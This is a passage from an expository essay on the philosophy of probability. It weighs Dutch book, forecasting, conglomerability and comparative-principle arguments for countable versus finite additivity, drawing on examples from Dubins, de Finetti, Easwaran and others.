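φₙ = c₁(1_A₁ − P(A₁)) + … + cₙ(1_Aₙ − P(Aₙ)).

Here 1_A equals 1 if A occurs and 0 otherwise. The bookmaker may use the limit φ of these totals if it exists in every state and there is a number L such that φₙ is always between −L and L. By Freedman's theorem, once these packages are added, there is a Dutch book against any agent whose probabilities are not countably additive. There is no such book against a countably additive agent. The totals in McGee's book are not bounded in this way, but those from selling every ticket in the fair lottery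 for nothing are, because the agent never loses more than $1.

Lopez-Wild uses this result to defend a Dutch book argument for countable additivity. If unlimited stakes are allowed, no credences are safe, so he agrees with McGee that a loss of that kind doesn't show irrationality. He argues that an avoidable certain loss does. But where Freedman requires a bound, he requires "convergence in mean". He defines this to mean that the expected values of the finite packages approach the expected value of the whole:

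lim E[φₙ] = E[φ].

The fair lottery does not meet this condition. The agent gives any finite set of tickets probability zero, so selling the first n tickets for nothing has an expected value of zero. Selling all the tickets loses $1 for certain, so its expected value is −$1, but the expected values of the finite sales stay at zero as n grows. In Dubins's example, the expected values approach a profit of 5.25 cents, while the whole package loses 10.7 cents.

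Lopez-Wild's argument requires each bet to be strictly favourable to the agent. If the first bet has an expected profit of m, every finite package that includes it has an expected profit of at least m. If the expected values converge as he requires, the infinite package does too. But a package that loses money in every state cannot have a positive expected profit. So no finitely additive agent is vulnerable to the kind of book he describes, and his premise that every failure of countable additivity creates one is false as stated.

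At exactly fair prices, a certain loss can meet the condition, but only if it has no positive lower bound. A loss of 1/i dollars in state i is an example, and de Finetti's definition already exempts it.

The mistake comes from Lopez-Wild's use of the dominated convergence theorem to show that bounded packages converge in mean. The theorem assumes countable additivity, but the agent he is arguing against has probabilities that are not countably additive.

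Freedman's condition avoids this problem because it concerns only amounts of money. *Coherence of Countably Many Bets* (Stern and Kadane 2013) gives another condition that works. It requires the agent's total gain to converge in every state, and the sum of |cᵢ| × P(Aᵢ) to be finite. The second requirement means that the bookmaker and the agent exchange only a finite amount of money when they make the bets. If an agent has finitely additive prices for a whole field of events, the agent avoids uniform sure loss from these packages exactly when the prices are also countably additive. The book against the fair lottery meets both requirements, since every ticket has a price of zero, but McGee's does not.

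They also show why it isn't enough for the total price to converge. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges, but its sum depends on the order of its terms. A bookmaker could therefore sell the agent a package of tickets in one order and buy it back in another, leaving the agent with no tickets and less money. Allowing such trades would make even the uniform distribution on an interval incoherent.

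With a suitable condition, Lopez-Wild's argument shows that a countably additive agent can safely accept a large class of infinite packages that a merely finitely additive agent cannot. It does not show that the finitely additive agent must accept them. The rule that a bounded limit of fair bets is fair is equivalent to countable additivity, so de Finetti's charge of circularity applies again. The agent in Dubins's example can also avoid the loss without changing credences, by refusing the package. The agent already has a reason to refuse, because it values the package at −10.7 cents.

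### Strictly favourable bets

Requiring agents to avoid every infinite book at exactly fair prices may also be too strict. Under a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, for example, an agent who sells a $1 ticket on every point at its fair price of zero loses $1. Avoiding such books would require complete additivity, which rules out continuous distributions, and few people would accept that.

In *Why Countable Additivity?*, Easwaran argues that one can avoid this result without giving up the argument for countable additivity. Following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, he assumes only that agents accept bets at prices strictly better than fair. Selling a ticket for nothing can only lose money, so an agent may decline. In the fair infinite lottery, the bookmaker can instead pay 1/3 of a dollar for the first ticket, 1/9 for the second, 1/27 for the third and so on. Each sale favours the agent,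 but the agent collects only 50 cents in total and pays out $1 on the winning ticket, losing 50 cents. This can't work for the points of an interval, because uncountably many positive payments add up to an infinite amount. Easwaran also requires the sums that change hands at the start to be finite, which excludes McGee's book.

Called-off bets weaken this argument because the bookmaker gives up a margin only on the bet that stands, so the margins don't accumulate. Arntzenius and colleagues describe an agent who throws a dart at a board. The agent's credence that the dart lands in a region R is 1/3, but it is 2/3 conditional on any cell of an uncountable partition. Such credences can be countably additive. The agent accepts a bet that loses $3 if the dart lands in R and wins $2 otherwise. For each cell, the agent also accepts a called-off bet that wins $2 if the dart lands in R and loses $3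 otherwise. Each bet that stands has an expected profit of 33 cents, but the agent always loses $1 overall.

Easwaran could reply that these cells have probability zero, so a bet that is in force in only one of them adds nothing to the agent's expected profit. A finitely additive agent cannot say this about Dubins's example, where every value of I has positive probability. So the restriction to favourable bets can still separate countable from complete additivity, but it must exclude bets that are favourable only given an event of probability zero.

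### Forecasts instead of bets

De Finetti had a second test of coherence, and Howson says de Finetti came to prefer it because betting prices can reflect strategy as well as belief. The agent states a forecast for each event and receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasts fail the test if a rival set would have a total penalty lower by at least a fixed amount in every state. This test and the betting test agree when there are finitely many forecasts, but Schervish and colleagues found that they can differ when there are infinitely many.

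In the fair lottery, an agent who forecasts zero for every ticket has a total penalty of 1, whichever ticket wins. If a rival gives ticket i the forecast qᵢ and ticket w wins, the rival's total penalty is

1 − 2q_w + (q₁² + q₂² + …).

The rival does better only if 2q_w is greater than the sum of the squares. If that sum is finite, its forecasts must shrink towards zero, so the rival does better for at most finitely many tickets. No rival does better in every state. Schervish and colleagues proved the same for any countable set of unconditional forecasts, under technical conditions on the penalties. So the sure loss from selling every ticket has no counterpart when the agent makes forecasts.

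Conditional forecasts differ from bets because an agent who has to forecast J for every value of I cannot avoid the loss by refusing the package. In Dubins's example, the agent forecasts 1/2 for J = 1 overall and 1/3 given each value of I, and a conditional forecast is scored only if its condition is true. The total penalty is about 0.694 if J = 1 and 0.361 if J = 0. A rival who forecasts 5/12 in every case has penalties of about 0.681 and 0.347, which are lower by 1/72 in every state. As with the bets, this takes infinitely many forecasts, and no rival can beat a finite selection of them in this way. An agent who has to make all the forecasts is certain to get a lower penalty by reporting 5/12 throughout, although that is not the agent's credence in J = 1 either overall or given any value of I.

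## What does the conflict mean for an ideal agent that learns and decides?

De Finetti could dismiss the Dutch book against the agent in Dubins's example because it takes infinitely many bets. But if the agent learns something between bets, two bets are enough to guarantee a loss.

### Two trades and one observation

The starker case that Dubins sent to de Finetti shows how. The integer comes either from A, which produces n with probability 1/2ⁿ, or from B, the fair infinite lottery, which produces each n with probability 0. The agent gives each source a credence of 1/2, so the overall probability of n is 1/2 × 1/2ⁿ + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Since this is positive, the agent's credence in B given n is the ordinary ratio (1/2 × 0) / (1/2ⁿ⁺¹), which is zero for every n.

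A bookmaker makes two offers:

1. Before the number appears, the agent can pay $0.49 for a ticket that pays $1 if B is the mechanism. The agent values the ticket at $0.50 and buys it.
2. After the number appears, the agent can sell the ticket for $0.01. The agent is now certain that the ticket is worthless, and sells it.

The agent loses 48 cents, whatever the number is and whichever mechanism produced it.

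Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld called this pattern "reasoning to a foregone conclusion" in 1996. With Lévy's pairs of integers (i, j), anyone who controls which number the agent sees can even choose whether the agent becomes certain that i < j or certain that i ≥ j.

Giving each ticket in the lottery an infinitesimal probability ε instead of zero does not help much. The credence in B given n is then ε/(ε + 1/2ⁿ), which is still infinitesimal, so the agent still sells for a cent. The philosopher Alexander Pruss made this point, and *Repelling a Prussian charge with a solution to a paradox of Dubins* replies that the fault lies in how the agent updates. According to *The qualitative paradox of non-conglomerability*, an analogous failure arises, on plausible assumptions, for agents without numerical credences who only rank propositions by confidence.

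De Finetti's objection to infinite sums of bets does not apply directly to the trades that take place, because there are only two. But if the agent plans ahead before the number appears, the policy "sell for a cent, whatever n is" consists of infinitely many called-off sales, one for each n. Each sale is favourable on its own, but together they amount to selling a 50-cent ticket for a cent, and an agent who had to settle the whole policy in advance would refuse.

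According to Howson, de Finetti recommended that the agent in this case instead pick a threshold, bet on A if the number is at or below it, and bet on B if the number is above it. An agent who buys the ticket and sells it only if n is at most ten has an expected profit of about 1.5 cents. A higher threshold raises the expected profit very slightly, but removing the threshold produces the certain loss of 48 cents. The difficulty is that when the number is eleven, the agent must turn down a cent for the ticket despite having zero conditional credence in B.

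An agent who cannot stick to such a policy has a reason to avoid evidence. Suppose the agent may take either the ticket or $0.40. Without looking at the number, the agent would take the ticket, which is worth $0.50, but after looking, the agent would take the $0.40. The agent therefore expects beforehand to lose $0.10 by looking, even though looking is free.

### Must conditional credences become future credences?

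The second trade works only if the agent's credence after seeing n equals the earlier credence conditional on n. Zaffalon and Miranda argued in 2013 that an agent committed to this rule needs conglomerability. For example, if the agent decides today how each observation will change the ticket's price, and every observation lowers it below a cent, the agent has in effect agreed today to sell the ticket for a cent.

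Troffaes and Goldstein, in *Foundations for Temporal Reasoning Using Lower Previsions Without a Possibility Space*, object that nothing compels anyone to fix future beliefs now. People often learn things that don't match any partition they could have listed in advance, and they may also reconsider evidence they already had. The usual axioms do not require today's price for a called-off bet to be tomorrow's price. Troffaes and Goldstein therefore treat future beliefs as uncertain quantities. They keep a weaker link between times, which is that someone who is sure to prefer one gamble to another later should not have the opposite preference now.

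That weaker principle still rules out the agent above if the agent knows it will conditionalise. Such an agent prefers the ticket today but knows that tomorrow it will prefer a cent to the ticket. A person can avoid the conflict by doubting that they will conditionalise, but an ideal agent that knows it always conditionalises can't have that doubt.

Howson (2014), in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation*, used a similar principle, Reflection, to defend finite additivity. Reflection requires an agent's credence in a claim, given that their future credence in it will be p, to be p. The agent knows that conditionalising will take their credence in B to zero, so Reflection requires that credence to be zero already. Howson thought it absurd that an updating rule should dictate the starting credences, and concluded that conditionalising was the wrong way to learn here.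 He later gave up that view as a strategy of despair.

The argument from learning covers only partitions that the agent might observe. An agent who will only ever see i could keep credences that are conglomerable in the partition by i but not in the partition by j. But an agent who has to be ready for any experiment with countably many results needs conglomerability in every countable partition, which requires countable additivity.

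### Larger partitions

If learning requires countable additivity, it may require more. Suppose an agent has countably additive credences about a fair coin toss and a point drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent then learns that the result is one of three: heads with the point y, tails with y/2, or tails with y/2 + 1/2. Every possible result belongs to exactly one such triple, so the triples form a partition with uncountably many cells.

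Each triple has probability zero, so the ratio formula doesn't determine probabilities conditional on it. De Finetti and Dubins's theory of conditional probability allows the agent to treat the three results in a triple as equally likely. The agent's credence in tails is then 2/3 given each triple, although it is 1/2 overall. A bookmaker can sell this agent a ticket on heads for $0.49 and buy it back for $0.34 after the agent observes the triple, so the agent is certain to lose $0.15.

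A different choice of conditional credences would avoid the failure in this partition, but Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved in 2017 that no such choice works for every partition. *Basic ideas underlying conglomerability and disintegrability* (Berti, Miranda and Rigo, 2017) states the result for any infinite cardinal κ (the size of an infinite set). A probability is κ-additive if, for any increasing family of at most κ events, the probability of the union is the least upper bound of the events' probabilities. If a probability is not κ-additive, conglomerability fails in some partition with at most κ cells.

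The theorem assumes conditional probabilities of the de Finetti–Dubins kind and a sufficiently rich collection of events. It also assumes that κ is not "weakly inaccessible", which excludes certain infinities so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist. Under these conditions, only completely additive probabilities are safe in partitions of every size, and the uniform distribution is not completely additive.

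Andrei Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability avoids the failures by deriving the weights within a triple from the whole partition. As y moves through a short interval of length δ, the heads results have probability δ/2, while each of the two sets of tails results has probability δ/4, because y/2 moves only half as far. The weights are therefore 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and tails gets 1/2 as it should. But the probability given an event now depends on the partition the event came from as well as on the event itself. Stewart and Nielsen (2021), in *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle*, also point out that the required conditional probabilities sometimes do not exist, and sometimes exist but fail to give probability one to what the agent has just learned.

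No instrument reports a real number to infinitely many decimal places. If every report is a finite string of symbols, there are only countably many possible reports, so one might consider only countable partitions. This is a good reason not to worry about the triples, but the same argument may also justify considering only finite partitions, since an instrument with a fixed number of digits has only finitely many possible reports. Finitely additive probabilities are always conglomerable in finite partitions.

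### The comparative principle

Easwaran adapts from Pruss a reason to stop at countable additivity that does not depend on bets or instruments. Under his comparative principle, no probability function can give every cell of a partition a strictly higher probability than another probability function does. Otherwise there could be two lotteries with the same tickets and one winner each, and every ticket-holder in the first would do better to switch to the second.

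The fair infinite lottery violates the principle because tossing a fair coin until it lands heads and counting the tosses gives every number a higher probability. Dubins's example with I and J violates it too, since the value i has probability 3/2ⁱ⁺² there and 4/2ⁱ⁺² with the coin. In general, if the probabilities in a countable partition add up to 1 − ε, one can raise them all by adding ε/2 to the first, ε/4 to the second and so on.

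No probability function can assign a higher value than another to every cell of an uncountable partition, because none gives positive values to uncountably many incompatible events. The principle therefore covers partitions of all sizes but excludes only failures of countable additivity.

Stewart and Nielsen doubt that this will persuade anyone who did not already accept countable additivity. They consider countable partitions whose cells all have positive probability. In these, the comparative principle is equivalent to disintegrability, which requires every event's probability to equal the weighted sum of its conditional probabilities:

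P(X) = P(X given h₁) × P(h₁) + P(X given h₂) × P(h₂) + …

Disintegrability implies conglomerability, but the converse fails. Their counterexample has two equally likely sources of a number. Source C produces n with probability 1/2ⁿ. Source D's probabilities add up to less than one and are chosen so that the credence in C given n is 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ.

| Number | Probability | Credence in C | Value of $2 if C, minus $1 if the number is 1 |
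|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | – | 1/2 | $0.75 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | $1.00 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 3/4 | $1.50 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 5/8 | $1.25 |
| 4 | 1/18 | 9/16 | $1.125 |

The credence in C rises whatever number is observed, but conglomerability still holds here because the rise can be arbitrarily small. An agent who sells a ticket on C before the observation and buys it back afterwards is certain to lose money, but the loss has no positive minimum. The same trade with the gamble in the last column loses at least 25 cents, because that gamble is worth $0.75 before the observation and at least $1 afterwards. By a theorem of Dubins, whenever disintegrability fails, some gamble guarantees a positive minimum loss in this way.

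So people who tolerate failures of conglomerability have little reason to accept a stronger requirement. Stewart and Nielsen add that satisfying the comparative principle in every partition is equivalent to conglomerability in every countable partition, which again raises the question of why one should stop at countable partitions. This second point is weaker, because two rules can exclude the same credences even if only one of them has to mention countability. Stewart and Nielsen themselves don't expect to persuade readers who find the principle compelling.

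Easwaran's principle can also demand more than countable additivity, depending on which events have probabilities. Take a set of the smallest uncountable size in which each point has probability zero. Ulam constructed a table of its subsets with uncountably many rows and countably many columns. Sets in the same column never overlap, and the sets in each row cover all but countably many points. If the probability is countably additive, every row must contain a set with positive probability. Since there are only countably many columns, some column contains uncountably many of these sets. They do not overlap, so their probabilities would add up to more than one.

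A countably additive probability that assigns a probability to every set in the table must therefore put all its mass on countably many points, which makes it completely additive. Defenders of countable additivity usually reply by leaving such sets without probabilities, whereas a merely finitely additive probability can assign probabilities to all of them.

The principle also becomes stricter if "more likely" can distinguish events of probability zero. In the coin example, suppose one agent knows that the coin landed heads and another knows that it landed tails. Each triple contains one possible result for the first agent and two for the second. If two possible results are more likely than one, every triple is more likely for the second agent, and the principle rules out ordinary uniform credences. Easwaran's argument is therefore safest when "more likely" means only "has a higher numerical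 probability".

### What finite additivity makes possible

Finite additivity also has advantages for an agent who has to act. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019) study rules for choosing under uncertainty, including rules that choose at random, in *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory*. A minimax rule minimizes the worst expected loss over all possible states. Sometimes no countably additive rule does this. Suppose an agent must name a positive integer a and then loses 1/a dollars. Every countably additive lottery over the integers has a positive expected loss, and some other lottery has a smaller one. A fair lottery on all the positive integers, which is only finitely additive, has an expected loss of zero. Schervish and colleagues prove that if agents may use finitely additive lotteries, every decision problem whose losses have a lower bound has a minimax rule.

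It is less clear how much this benefits the agent, since the agent loses something whatever integer comes up. Expected losses can also depend on the order of averaging. Suppose two players each name an integer using a fair infinite lottery, and the higher number wins. Given any number the opponent might name, the first player is certain to name a higher one. The opponent can reason the same way. The theorem avoids this ambiguity by averaging over the agent's own lottery first.

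Finitely additive probabilities also have the advantage of existing in some cases where countably additive ones do not. A theorem Amer published in 1985 implies that the sentences of propositional logic are such a case, if there are infinitely many basic sentences p₁, p₂, … and equivalent sentences count as one. To see why, we can divide the basic sentences into blocks of two, three, four and so on. A block of m basic sentences has 2ᵐ possible assignments of true and false, so at least one assignment, described by a sentence Bₘ, has a probability of at most 1/2ᵐ. The probabilities of B₂, B₃, B₄, … therefore add up to at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2.

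In the algebra of sentences, the counterpart of the union of the Bₘ is the strongest sentence that every Bₘ entails, which is the tautology. Any sentence that is not a tautology is false in some possible case. Because it contains only finitely many basic sentences, the Bₘ of some later block can be true in a case where the sentence is false, so that Bₘ does not entail it. The tautology has probability one, but countable additivity would allow it at most 1/2.

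The same credences are countably additive if one treats them as probabilities of sets of complete theories. A complete theory settles the truth of every sentence, and each sentence corresponds to the set of complete theories in which it is true. The union of the sets for the Bₘ is not the whole space, because it leaves out every theory in which all the chosen assignments are false. Those theories account for the missing probability, although no single sentence is true in exactly those theories. By the compactness theorem of logic, if infinitely many sentences cover the whole space, then finitely many of them do. Finite additivity on sentences is therefore enough for a standard theorem to extend the credences to a countably additive probability on sets of theories. This makes the example a weak argument for finite additivity, since the agent can satisfy countable additivity without changing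 its credence in any sentence.

### Infinite sets as limits

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that failures of conglomerability came from careless handling of limits. *The qualitative paradox of non-conglomerability* quotes his view that an infinite set has no properties in probability theory until one specifies how it arises from finite sets. For the two mechanisms, this means replacing B with a fair lottery on the first M integers. If M is 1,000, the agent's credence in B is below 0.01 when n is 1, 2 or 3, but above 1/2 when n is between 10 and 1,000. The agent sells the ticket for a cent only if n is at most 3 or above 1,000, so there is no sure loss. Raising M moves these boundaries upwards, but B still usually produces numbers that support B. However, the agent must choose some M, and de Finetti objected to this kind of forced opinion.

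Some writers on artificial intelligence apply Jaynes's diagnosis to Lévy's pairs when they discuss ideal reasoners. They say the two ways of conditioning agree on a grid with finitely many rows and columns, and conflict only when someone calls the grid infinite without saying how its sides grow. They also side with Arntzenius and colleagues on McGee's Dutch book. In work on reasoners that assign probabilities to sentences, including sentences about their own probabilities, the credences are finitely additive on the algebra of sentences. Commentators have pointed out that these credences correspond to countably additive probabilities on the space of complete theories.
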